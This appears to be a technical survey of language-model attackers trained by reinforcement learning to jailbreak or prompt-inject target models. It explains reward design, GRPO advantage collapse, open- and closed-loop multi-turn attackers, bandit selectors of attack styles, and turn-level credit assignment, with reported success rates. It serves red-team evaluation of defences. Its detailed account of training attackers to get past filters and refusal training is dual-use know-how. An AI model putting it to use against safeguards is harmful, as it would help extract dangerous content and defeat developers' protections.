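# Jailbreak attackers trained by reinforcement learning: how they adapt to a target's defences and how far they generalise

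## Jailbreaks, layered defences and attackers trained by reward

Companies that release large language models train them to decline some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a message, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, and developers employ testers, or red teams, to find more of them before release. Testing by hand is slow and expensive, so since 2022 researchers have also used language models to find jailbreaks. One model writes attacks on a second, and training rewards the first whenever the second breaks its safety rules. Some of the resulting attackers adapt to the replies they get, and some work against models they were not trained against. Both abilities affect what a developer can conclude when an attack on its defences fails.

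### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, a related but distinct attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attack overrides. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user's intent by hiding instructions in data that the model reads while doing the user's work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an attacker model for internal testing, lists emails, webpages, tool responses and code repositories as places where such instructions might be hidden. Jailbreaks tend to produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections usually harm a particular user, for instance by sending private files to a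 stranger.

Much of the newest work on trained attackers concerns prompt injection, where the training method is nearly the same as for jailbreaks. Prompt injection is often easier to score, because one can check, for example, whether the target sent out a file. Scoring a jailbreak requires a judge (a classifier, a model or a rule that decides whether the attack succeeded) to determine whether a reply is harmful, and judges are unreliable.

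### What stands between the attacker and the answer

A commercial chatbot is usually more than a model. The user's message may first go through an input filter, a separate classifier that blocks messages it scores as harmful. The model then receives the message with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Refusal training has also adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it declines harmful requests. Finally, an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The target of an attack is this whole arrangement. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) built small targets from public parts, using the classifiers Llama Guard or ShieldGemma to filter the input and output of an open model.

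An attack has to get through every layer in the same attempt. If the filters let through one attempt in ten and the model complies with one in ten of those, one attempt in a hundred works. An attacker often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal, which is one reason researchers treat the problem as partially observable.

How much the attacker can see also depends on access, for which Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

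- With the **weights**, an attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- With **output probabilities**, an attacker sees how likely the target was to produce each word, and so can tell a near miss from a flat refusal.
- With **text only**, an attacker sees the reply and nothing else, like an ordinary customer.

Reinforcement learning needs only text access to the target, because it requires a score for each reply but no knowledge of how the target computed it. Access to the weights helps less than one might expect, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable on language models for roughly that reason, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Training with text-only access can still take a great many queries, so a developer can make it harder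 by limiting queries, although this doesn't fix anything in the model.

### Learning to attack from a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe a loop for training an attacker this way. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a classifier scores the reply for harmfulness. An update to the attacker's weights then makes prompts that drew high-scoring replies more likely.

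The field's standard vocabulary fits this loop closely. The attacker is a *policy*: a rule, here usually a language model, that maps what it has seen so far to what it does next. What it does is the *action*, usually a message. What it has seen is the *observation*, and the judge's score is the *reward*. One attacker message with the target's reply makes a turn, and a complete attack conversation, from first turn to last, is a *trajectory*. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, write the policy's choice at turn *t* as

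xₜ ~ π( · | x₀, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁ )

Here x₀ is the harmful request that the attacker tries to get answered, the other x's are the attacker's earlier messages, the y's are the target's replies, and π is the policy. The judge scores each reply between 0 and 1. The conversation ends when a score reaches a threshold or the turns run out, and training adjusts π to raise the average reward. A simpler policy may take only x₀ as input and write a single message.

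### Origins, 2022 to 2024

One of the first attackers of this sort came from DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write opening questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher, and a smaller classifier scored the chatbot's replies for offensiveness. Without further training, Gopher generated half a million questions, which drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. The policy had learned to repeat one rewarded pattern, a narrowing that later work calls mode collapse, despite a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human testers, but they drew fewer offensive replies. When announcing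 the work, Perez and colleagues presented the method as one of many components that developers would need.

A jailbreak has to extract an answer to a particular harmful question, which is a narrower goal than provoking an offensive reply to any question. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) pursued this narrower goal with a much smaller learner. Its agent, a simple neural network, chose among five ways of rewriting a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate language model did the rewriting. The reward measured how closely the target's reply resembled a reference answer from a model without safety training. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack succeeded on 52.5% of test questions against Llama2-70b-chat, compared with 15.0% for the best of five earlier attacks. Choosing the rewrites at random did notably worse, so learning which to choose improved the attack. The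 agent saw only the current prompt, not the target's replies, which were used to compute the reward in training and to decide when to stop.

Chen and colleagues gave the agent so few options because it never succeeded when they let it build prompts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A pretrained language model largely avoids that problem because it can already write fluent text before it receives any reward. Most recent work trains the attacker model itself, as Perez and colleagues did. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), from OpenAI, trains such a model to produce attacks that are varied as well as successful. The algorithms have changed more than the setup. Perez and colleagues used an actor-critic method, most of their successors used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and many attackers from 2025 on use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

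### GRPO and the trouble with zeros

A training algorithm can learn from a score by comparing it with an expected score. PPO predicts the expected score with a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples a group of attempts at the same task, then compares each attempt's score with the other scores in the group. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses GRPO for jailbreaking partly because the rewards are sparse and gave PPO too little to learn from.

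The comparison yields a number for each attempt, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If an attacker makes four attempts at one harmful request and only the first succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The squared distances, 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The update then makes the words of the successful attempt more likely and the words of the others less likely. Some work, including the derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. In a conversation, the basic version of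 GRPO assigns the same advantage to every turn. *MJ* (2026) points out that this obscures which turn made the difference, a problem known as credit assignment.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 0.0433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
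| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group contributes nothing to the update, no matter how many queries it used. This is common even in ordinary training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 28 to 45% of training batches on mathematics problems.

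For an attacker facing a strong defence it can be the whole story. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When a single attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *K* attempts is informative with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With *K* = 4 and *s* = 0.25, a group is informative 68% of the time. At the one-in-a-hundred rate of the layered target above, this falls to about 4%, and at one in a thousand to about 0.4%. Larger groups are informative more often but need more samples. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, is informative 47% of the time at *s* = 0.01. A lone success in such a group also gets an advantage of nearly 8, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this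 bias towards questions where almost every answer is wrong or almost every answer is right. If *s* is zero, no group is informative, whatever its size.

Yin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it ended with a 0% success rate in prompt injection, even with ten tries per test case. When they trained the same starting model on a series of easier targets first, it reached 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. The 0% result came from the training procedure, so a developer who relied on it would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

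Another remedy is a graded reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer. *Learning to Inject* (2026) relies on the fact that rewards can all be low and still provide a training signal, as long as they differ. The table's second row shows a drawback. A best score of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a full success, because the division removes the scale, so GRPO will reinforce a judge's small errors as strongly as real progress when nothing else separates the attempts.

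The evidence on graded rewards is mixed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained small agents with PPO and compared a graded reward with an all-or-nothing one. The graded reward did better on every target that had filters around the model. The all-or-nothing reward did better on Qwen3-4B without filters, which was easier to jailbreak, by 63.1% to 46.4%. They suggest that partial credit helps when success is rare but misleads the agent when it only loosely tracks success.

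### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. ASR@k allows *k* tries per request and counts the request as broken if any of them works. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 5% chance per try thus becomes 40% over ten tries. Published rates often differ in how many tries they allow, and their labels do not always show the number. OpenAI reports GPT‑Red's success as an average over single attempts. Chen and colleagues let their agent restart from several prompts and counted a question as a failure only when all of them had failed, so their 52.5% is closer to ASR@k than to ASR@1.

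The formula holds for one request with a fixed *p*, but it can be badly wrong when applied to the average ASR@1 of a whole benchmark. A benchmark's ASR@10 has to be measured by running the extra tries. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the best attacker of Yin and colleagues had an ASR@1 of 18.3%. The formula predicts an ASR@10 of 87% from that average, but the measured figure was 45.0%, probably because *p* varies a great deal from case to case. If half the cases had a *p* of 36.6% and the other half could not be broken at all, the average would still be 18.3%, and ten tries would break just under half of all cases.

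## What it means for an attacker to adapt at run time

If some targets are vulnerable to one approach and others to another, an attacker can make better use of ten tries once it has worked out which kind of target it faces. Many papers call their attackers adaptive with something like this in mind, but they use the word for several different things, only some of which happen at run time, after training has finished.

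### Four things called adaptation

Security researchers usually call an attack adaptive when a person has studied the defence and redesigned the attack to get past it. The resulting attack may still be a fixed set of texts.

A training run can redesign the attack, as when Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker's weights adapt to the target during training but are fixed at run time.

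A policy can also adapt with its weights frozen, by basing its next message on the target's latest reply. The information it adapts to is held only in the conversation history, which the network takes as input, and is lost when the conversation ends.

Finally, a selector can control one or more frozen attackers, choosing what to send next based on what has worked so far. It updates its estimates of success as it goes and can keep them across many requests.

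| What changes | Where the information sits | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's design of the attack | The person's notes and code | Before run time |
| The attacker's weights | The weights | In training, before run time |
| The next message | The conversation history | At run time, within a conversation |
| The choice of attacker or instruction | Running estimates of success | At run time, often across requests |

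Once training ends, an attack policy can react to replies or work under a selector, but it cannot redesign or retrain itself. A developer who tests a frozen policy against a new defence therefore learns how well it reacts, but very little about how it would perform after a week of training against that defence.

### An attacker that never reads a reply

A closed-loop policy is one whose next message depends on the target's replies, as in the formula from He and colleagues. An open-loop policy writes its whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts:

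(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) ~ π( · | x₀)

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, built an attacker of this sort. Given a harmful request, it writes up to seven messages in one go, and a program sends them in order whatever the target replies. The target sees the conversation build up, including its own earlier answers, but the attacker never sees those answers.

Training has two stages. The attacker first learns from multi-turn plans that it wrote itself, so that it stops refusing the task and keeps to a usable format. GRPO then improves the plans. A program runs each plan against a training target, and another model scores the last reply:

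reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still addresses the original request. It multiplies the rest of the reward, so a long answer about a harmless neighbouring topic receives almost no reward. For example, with alignment 0.1, risk 0.1 and detail 0.9, the reward is 0.05. The target's replies affect the attacker's weights during training, so the attacker is "open loop" only at run time.

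Feng and colleagues left out the target's replies for two reasons. An attacker that reads them has to learn what to do after every reply it might get, which makes the search space far larger. If the target politely deflects an early message, the attacker may also follow the deflection onto a harmless topic and never come back.

On a single try, the blind attacker succeeded on 80.1% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, averaged over three targets. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 46.2%. On 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, the averages were 75.0% and 55.1%. So reinforcement learning can produce a strong multi-turn attacker that doesn't adapt at run time.

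It is harder to say whether reading replies would have made SEMA stronger. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a closed-loop attacker, which reads replies, against GPT-4.1. They compared it with a SEMA attacker built on the same base model, using three target models that the closed-loop attacker had not trained against. On HarmBench the closed-loop attacker succeeded more often on all three, with rates of 82.0 to 88.5% against SEMA's 71.5 to 79.5%. On AdvBench SEMA did better on two of the three. Both attackers had trained on AdvBench requests, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that writing every turn at once overfits to familiar requests, while reading replies gives more flexibility on new ones. That may be right, but it remains a conjecture, because the attackers also differ in their rewards, their training targets and the number of turns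 they may use.

### The defence as a hidden state

An attacker has reason to read the target's replies because it cannot observe the defence, *d*, directly. The defence might be a strict input filter, a lenient filter with a well-trained model behind it, or anything else a developer might deploy. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable decision process, in which the agent has to act on evidence about a state it can't see. Each message the attacker sends moves the conversation along and also draws out a reply that is evidence about *d*.

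Suppose the attacker starts with a probability b(d) for each possible defence. After sending message *x* and getting reply *y*, it should update by Bayes' rule:

new b(d) = b(d) × P(y | x, d) / P(y | x)

P(y | x, d) is the chance of reply *y* if the defence is *d*, given the conversation so far, and P(y | x) is the average of that chance over all the defences, weighted by b. A reply that every defence is equally likely to give does not change the probabilities. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes a multi-turn attack in related terms, as a conversation with a goal, a state at each turn and a limit on the number of turns.

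A language model might learn to behave roughly as if it calculated this formula, even if it doesn't. Research on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to be a fast learner, shows how this could happen. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights. Within each task, the network learned quickly by using observations, actions and rewards to update its internal state, which it kept from one episode to the next. On new small-scale tasks, the trained network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees.

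The network learned to explore without explicit instruction. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training objective was the total reward over several episodes in the same task, so identifying the task early led to more reward.

RL² maps fairly naturally onto jailbreaking, with the target in place of the task and the conversation history in place of the internal state. But RL² received rewards while it was learning a new task, whereas an attacker with text-only access has to judge from the target's replies whether it is getting closer. The bigger difference is that RL² learned to tell tasks apart because its training tasks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their multi-turn attacker against only one model, as did Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *SEMA-Auto*, a closed-loop successor to SEMA. A policy trained this way can learn what to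 do after a refusal, but little in its training would teach it to identify which defence it is facing, because the defence never changed.

The SEMA-Auto results are consistent with this. The attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on fewer than 5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-5.4, although it could read every reply. An attacker of the same design trained against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 76.9%. Bullwinkel and colleagues list training against a diverse pool of defenders as future work.

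### When a reply is worth reading

A small example shows how much, if anything, an attacker can gain by adapting. A target has either defence A or defence B, with equal probability. The attacker has two approaches and two tries. Approach 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and 0.1 against B. Approach 2 succeeds with probability 0.1 against A and 0.6 against B. Given the defence, the tries are independent.

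If the attacker uses approach 1 twice, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 against A and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 against B, an average of 0.515. If it uses each approach once, a plan it can choose before it starts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 against either defence.

An attacker that reacts to the target starts with approach 1 and switches to approach 2 if that fails. By Bayes' rule, switching is the right choice, because a failure lowers the probability of A from 50% to 0.2 / 0.65, or 31%. Approach 2 then has a 45% chance of working and approach 1 only 25%. But the overall success rate is still 64%, because switching after a failure sends exactly the same messages as the fixed plan.

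The same is true of any attacker that learns only whether each try worked and stops at the first success. Whenever it chooses its next try, all the earlier ones have failed, so it could have listed its tries in advance. Chen and colleagues' agent was in this position, because it used the target's replies at run time only to decide when to stop. Stopping early saves queries but doesn't make the attack succeed on more requests.

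Adaptation helps only if the target's replies contain more information than the refusal itself. Suppose A's filter returns a stock notice, while B's model declines in its own words. The attacker now repeats approach 1 after failing against A and switches after failing against B. Its success rate rises to 84% against A and stays at 64% against B, for an average of 74%. The extra ten points come entirely from the difference in wording, so a developer could remove the gain by making the refusals identical.

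| How the attacker uses two tries | Against A | Against B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach 1 twice | 84% | 19% | 51.5% |
| Each approach once, planned in advance | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Approach 1, then switch after a failure | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Approach 1, then choose by what the refusal reveals | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| Defence known from the start | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A reply can also give a hint that is too weak to use. Suppose the attacker can guess the defence from the refusal, and is right with probability *q* whichever defence it faces. The failure of approach 1 is already evidence for B, so a hint of A changes the best next move only when *q* is above 9/13, about 69%. Below that, the attacker does best to ignore the hint and switch approaches anyway. Above it, the attacker's success rate is 0.415 + 0.325*q*. An attacker that guesses right 80% of the time therefore succeeds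 67.5% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points more than with the fixed plan.

Identifying the defence can also use up a turn, and a short conversation may leave too few tries to make up for it. Suppose the refusals reveal nothing, but a harmless opening question would identify the defence for certain. With two messages in all, asking the question leaves one try, which succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the fixed plan. With three messages, it leaves two tries suited to the defence and an 84% success rate, compared with 76.6% for the best fixed plan of three tries.

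### Selectors that learn which attack to send

The argument about pass-or-fail feedback applies to a single request. Across many requests, even a bare record of successes is useful, because what worked on the last fifty may work on the next. Selectors use this record by treating the choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and has to divide its tries between the option that looks best and the ones it knows little about.

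*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attackers, each specialised in one style, such as slang or role play. All ten use the same seven-billion-parameter model, each with its own small set of added weights. The specialists were trained with GRPO and rewarded when Llama Guard classified their prompts as unsafe. Because the reward didn't depend on replies, this training needed no target, and all the adaptation to a particular target happens at run time. A selector picks a style, the specialist in that style writes a prompt, and a smaller Llama Guard scores the target's reply. The selector then updates its estimate of how well that style works.

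Ziakas and colleagues tried two rules for picking. One takes the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The other, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", takes the style with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln t / n)

where *t* counts all tries so far, *n* counts the tries with that style, and *c* is √2. The second term is a bonus for styles with few tries, and it shrinks as the evidence comes in.

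With ten tries per request, both versions succeeded on at least 96% of test requests against three open models. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version reached 93.3%, compared with 82.4% for an earlier trained attacker that could not adapt to the target. With only one try, the UCB version did worse than the earlier attacker, at 29.8% compared with 48.2%, as one might expect from a selector that spends some of its tries exploring. All these figures come from a lenient judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This rule can greatly overstate success. In the SEMA experiments, an attacker called ActorAttack scored 88.3% against GPT-oss-20B by refusal phrases, but 6.5% when a language model judged whether the reply had met the request.

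A comparison within *Red-Bandit* is more informative, because the same judge scored every version. Ziakas and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning, the selector or both, and measured success on one try against Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Style chosen at random | Style chosen by the selector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained specialists | 55.8% | 58.7% |

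Most of the attack's strength comes from the specialists' training. The selector clearly helped the untrained attacker, but it added only 2.9 percentage points to the trained specialists. That is three requests on a test set of 104, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the selector's most-used styles to diagnose the target's weak spots. Their data give some reason to doubt this, because the two selection rules agreed on the most-used style for only one of four targets. If the most-used styles reflected the target, both rules should have found the same ones. A rule that mostly repeats its best option can settle on whatever happened to work early.

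Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, gave their selector many more options. The attacker is an off-the-shelf model, Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights never change. Only its instruction varies. Each instruction combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one or more of about 13,300 tactics that earlier researchers had collected. Even with a single tactic there are about 670 million combinations, so no selector could keep a separate record for each.

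The selector is a contextual bandit, which predicts the reward of an option from its features. A language model first turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In each trial, the selector samples 500 random combinations. A small network, with 2,201 weights when there is one tactic, estimates a score for each combination and how uncertain that score is. The selector then draws a random value from each estimate and sends the combination with the highest draw. It explores because uncertain combinations sometimes get high draws. After the judge scores the reply, the network updates. The selector is not allowed to reuse a combination that has succeeded, so it has to generalise to similar ones.

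The baseline was WildTeaming, an earlier system that combines the same texts at random. Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target, with one version of the selector that explored widely and one that quickly concentrated on what worked:

| Target | Random combination | Exploring selector | Concentrating selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
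| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The selector chooses the request as well as the tactic, so some of these large gains may come from choosing easy requests. Against Llama-3-70B, the concentrating selector had about five times as many successes as the random method (4,500 to 876), but covered only 22% more different requests (1,052 to 864). A developer would learn more about what the target will answer from the exploring selector, which had only 1,552 successes but covered 1,321 requests.

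In a further test on HarmBench, the requests were fixed and the selector, now frozen, chose only the tactics. With up to 150 tries per request, it succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in the comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, had reached 97.6% and 67.2%. However, even a 2% chance of success per try gives a 95% success rate over 150 independent tries. Showing that the selector helped would require testing randomly chosen tactics with the same 150 tries.

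### Telling adaptation from extra tries

One way to test whether a policy uses the replies it reads is to send its messages to one target but show it the replies of another. If it writes the same messages as before, it is open-loop, even if its formula includes the replies as an input. If the messages change but the success rate doesn't, the policy is reacting to the replies without getting anything useful from them, which is quite possible for a language model that has learned to keep a conversation going. If the success rate drops, the policy was getting useful information about this particular target from its replies.

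Zymet and colleagues ran an experiment close to this with their selector, letting it learn on one target and then using it on another without retraining. Against Mistral-7B, the concentrating selector succeeded in 55.5% of trials with experience from Llama-3-70B and 56.7% with experience from Mistral-7B itself, so almost nothing it had learned was specific to Mistral-7B. Against Llama-3-70B, however, it succeeded in 25.4% of trials with experience from Mistral-7B and 45.0% with experience from Llama-3-70B itself, so about half of its gain over random combination came from learning about that target.

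Together, the SEMA and SEMA-Auto experiments happen to compare replayed and live versions of the same multi-turn attackers. The SEMA experiments included several rivals that prompt a language model to choose each message based on the target's replies. Feng and colleagues had these rivals talk to GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o, extracted their messages, and replayed them to every target, so SEMA's lead over them is not evidence against live adaptation. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, the same rivals ran live. Against Llama-3.1-8B, on the same benchmark and with the same type of judge, Foot In The Door's success rate was 21.0% replayed and 42.9% live, and X-Teaming's was 24.2% replayed and 46.5% live. Chain of Attack improved slightly, from 11.0% to 15.6%. Crescendo and GOAT did no better live than replayed.

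Some of these attackers seem to make good use of the target's replies and others hardly any, but the comparison is rough. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini fell from 48.5% to 35.0% between the two papers even though it interacted with that model in both, so something else in the set-up must have changed. Some live attackers also stop as soon as a built-in judge accepts a reply, which raises their measured success without improving their choice of messages.

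A multi-turn attacker may succeed without adapting, because a target's replies are partly random and each message is another chance for it to comply. Resending one message the same number of times might work just as well. A fair test would compare the two at equal budgets, counting messages as well as tries, since one try may contain seven messages.

Against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, SEMA succeeded on 96.8% of requests within five tries, which is at most 35 messages, and on 99.7% within 20 tries. *Jailbreak-R1*, which sends a single message per try, reached 93.5% after 50 tries. The two attackers had different training, but on these figures a planned conversation works better than the same number of separate messages. SEMA doesn't read the target's replies, so reading them can't explain its advantage. An attacker can therefore succeed on nearly every request over many tries without using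 any information from the target.

So the resampling objection has to be tested on closed-loop attackers separately, with an open-loop attacker as the baseline. For SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues trained both kinds against each of four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6-Astra, and tested them on HarmBench. The closed-loop attacker led SEMA, the open-loop one, by 11.9 to 18.9 points on one try and by 3.2 to 10.7 points with ten tries each. Resampling made up for only part of the difference, and by a stricter judge the lead at ten tries was still 9.5 to 21.3 points.

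However, seeing the target's replies does not guarantee a more successful attacker. The closed-loop attacker of He and colleagues, trained against the same four models, did worse than SEMA on all of them at ten tries. Against GPT-6-Astra, it reached 9.4%, compared with 67.9% for SEMA. Differences in training can evidently matter more than whether the attacker sees the replies, so SEMA-Auto's lead may not come entirely from seeing them. One could separate the two effects by recording a closed-loop attacker's conversations and replaying its messages to a fresh copy of the same target. Both runs would send the same number of messages from the same policy, but only the live attacker would be responding to the replies it actually got.

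## How a policy learns to react over a conversation

A closed-loop attacker might send five messages before it gets a harmful answer. The judge scores the conversation as a whole, so the training algorithm has to determine which of the five messages contributed to the score. How it divides the credit affects how quickly the policy learns which reactions to the target's replies to repeat.

### Equal credit for every turn

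The usual starting point is GRPO, extended from single messages to conversations. For each harmful request, the attacker holds *G* separate conversations with the target, and the judge scores each one. He and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (1/|xᵢₜ|) Σₖ ( min( ρᵢₜₖ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β D ) ]

The subscript *i* indexes the conversations in the group, *t* the turns and *k* the tokens in a message. Tᵢ is the number of turns in a conversation, and |xᵢₜ| is the length of a message. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping ρ limits how much the policy can gain from one large change. *D* measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Âᵢ is the advantage from the earlier GRPO formula,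 computed from the scores of whole conversations.

The ratio has three subscripts but the advantage has only one, so every message in a conversation gets the same credit. In a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, all five messages of the successful conversation get an advantage of 1.73, even if the second one had no effect on the target. Every message in the failed conversations gets −0.58, including any good ones before a mistake.

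Given enough conversations, plain GRPO should find the useful messages even though it gives every message in a conversation equal credit. If one conversation in four succeeds, a message that makes no difference to the outcome gets a credit of 1.73 a quarter of the time and −0.58 the rest of the time, which averages out to zero. A message that helps will appear more often in successful conversations, so its average credit is positive. But each update uses only a few conversations, so these averages are noisy, and the policy may drop a useful message or pick up a useless habit before they settle.

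### Which turns did the work

He and colleagues measured how much individual turns matter before designing TRACE, their method for dividing credit. They deleted one turn other than the last from a finished conversation, removing both the attacker's message and the target's reply. They then had the target answer the attacker's unchanged final message again, and compared the judge's verdicts on the old and new answers.

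| Original conversation | With one turn deleted | Share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded | Fails | 47.1% |
| Succeeded | Still succeeds | 52.9% |
| Failed | Still fails | 94.1% |
| Failed | Succeeds | 5.9% |

In successful conversations, more than half of the earlier turns were redundant, meaning that the target would still have complied if any single one of them had been removed. Plain GRPO rewards these turns as much as the necessary ones.

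The shares are rough estimates, and He et al. call the test an approximate proxy. If two turns did the same job, the target may still comply when either one is deleted, so the test counts both as redundant. Deleting a turn can also leave the final message referring to something that is no longer there, which makes the turn look more necessary than it was.

Deleting a turn while keeping the final message fixed measures how the turn affected the target, but misses what an adaptive attacker learned from it. Suppose an early question reveals which defence the attacker faces, and the attacker chooses its final message accordingly. The target may still comply with that message when the question is deleted, in which case the test counts the question as redundant.

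He and colleagues also found that a message's value depends on when it comes. In successful conversations, a separate classifier rated most early messages harmless and later ones increasingly harmful. Failed conversations tended either to reach the harmful subject too soon or to stay harmless to the end. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. These are correlations, and the failed conversations probably include more of the difficult requests, so timing may not explain the outcome.

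### Moving credit between turns

TRACE keeps the GRPO objective but gives each turn its own advantage:

Âᵢₜ = mᵢₜ × Âᵢ + penaltyᵢₜ

The multiplier *m* averages 1 over a conversation, so it moves credit between turns without changing the total. The penalty is a small deduction for any turn the target refused.

In a successful conversation, TRACE runs the deletion test on every turn but the last and records how far the judge's score falls. It standardises these drops by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives a value zₜ for each turn, and then sets

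mₜ = (1 − λ) + λ × (T − 1) × exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The sum covers every turn except the last, which keeps a multiplier of 1. The constant λ controls how unequally credit can be divided among the turns. Suppose a five-turn conversation scores 0.95, deleting turn 2 lowers the score to 0.15, and deleting any other turn changes nothing. With λ at 0.5, turn 2 gets a multiplier of 2.04, and turns 1, 3 and 4 get 0.65 each. If the conversation's advantage is 1.73, turn 2 receives 3.53, the last turn receives 1.73, and turns 1, 3 and 4 receive 1.13 each, so the redundant turns still gain, but by less.

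Deleting a turn rarely rescues a failed conversation, so TRACE assigns blame differently there. It compares each message with those that came at the same point in successful conversations against the same target. A message takes more of the blame if it has strayed from the original request, or if its level of harmfulness is unusual for that point. The harmfulness part is

B = max( 0, Σ q² − q(message) )

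where the *q*'s are the shares of harmless, borderline and harmful messages at that turn in successful conversations. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.66. A harmless message then gets no extra blame, because 0.8 is more than 0.66, while a harmful one gets 0.56.

To see what each part contributes, He and colleagues trained attackers against three targets, adding one part at a time, and tested each attacker on the target it had trained against. The figures are averages over the three targets and three sets of requests:

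| Training of the three-billion-parameter attacker | Average ASR@1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29.01% |
| GRPO with equal credit | 72.37% |
| + credit by deletion in successful conversations | 77.45% |
| + uneven blame in failed conversations | 81.58% |
| + refusal penalty (full TRACE) | 84.96% |

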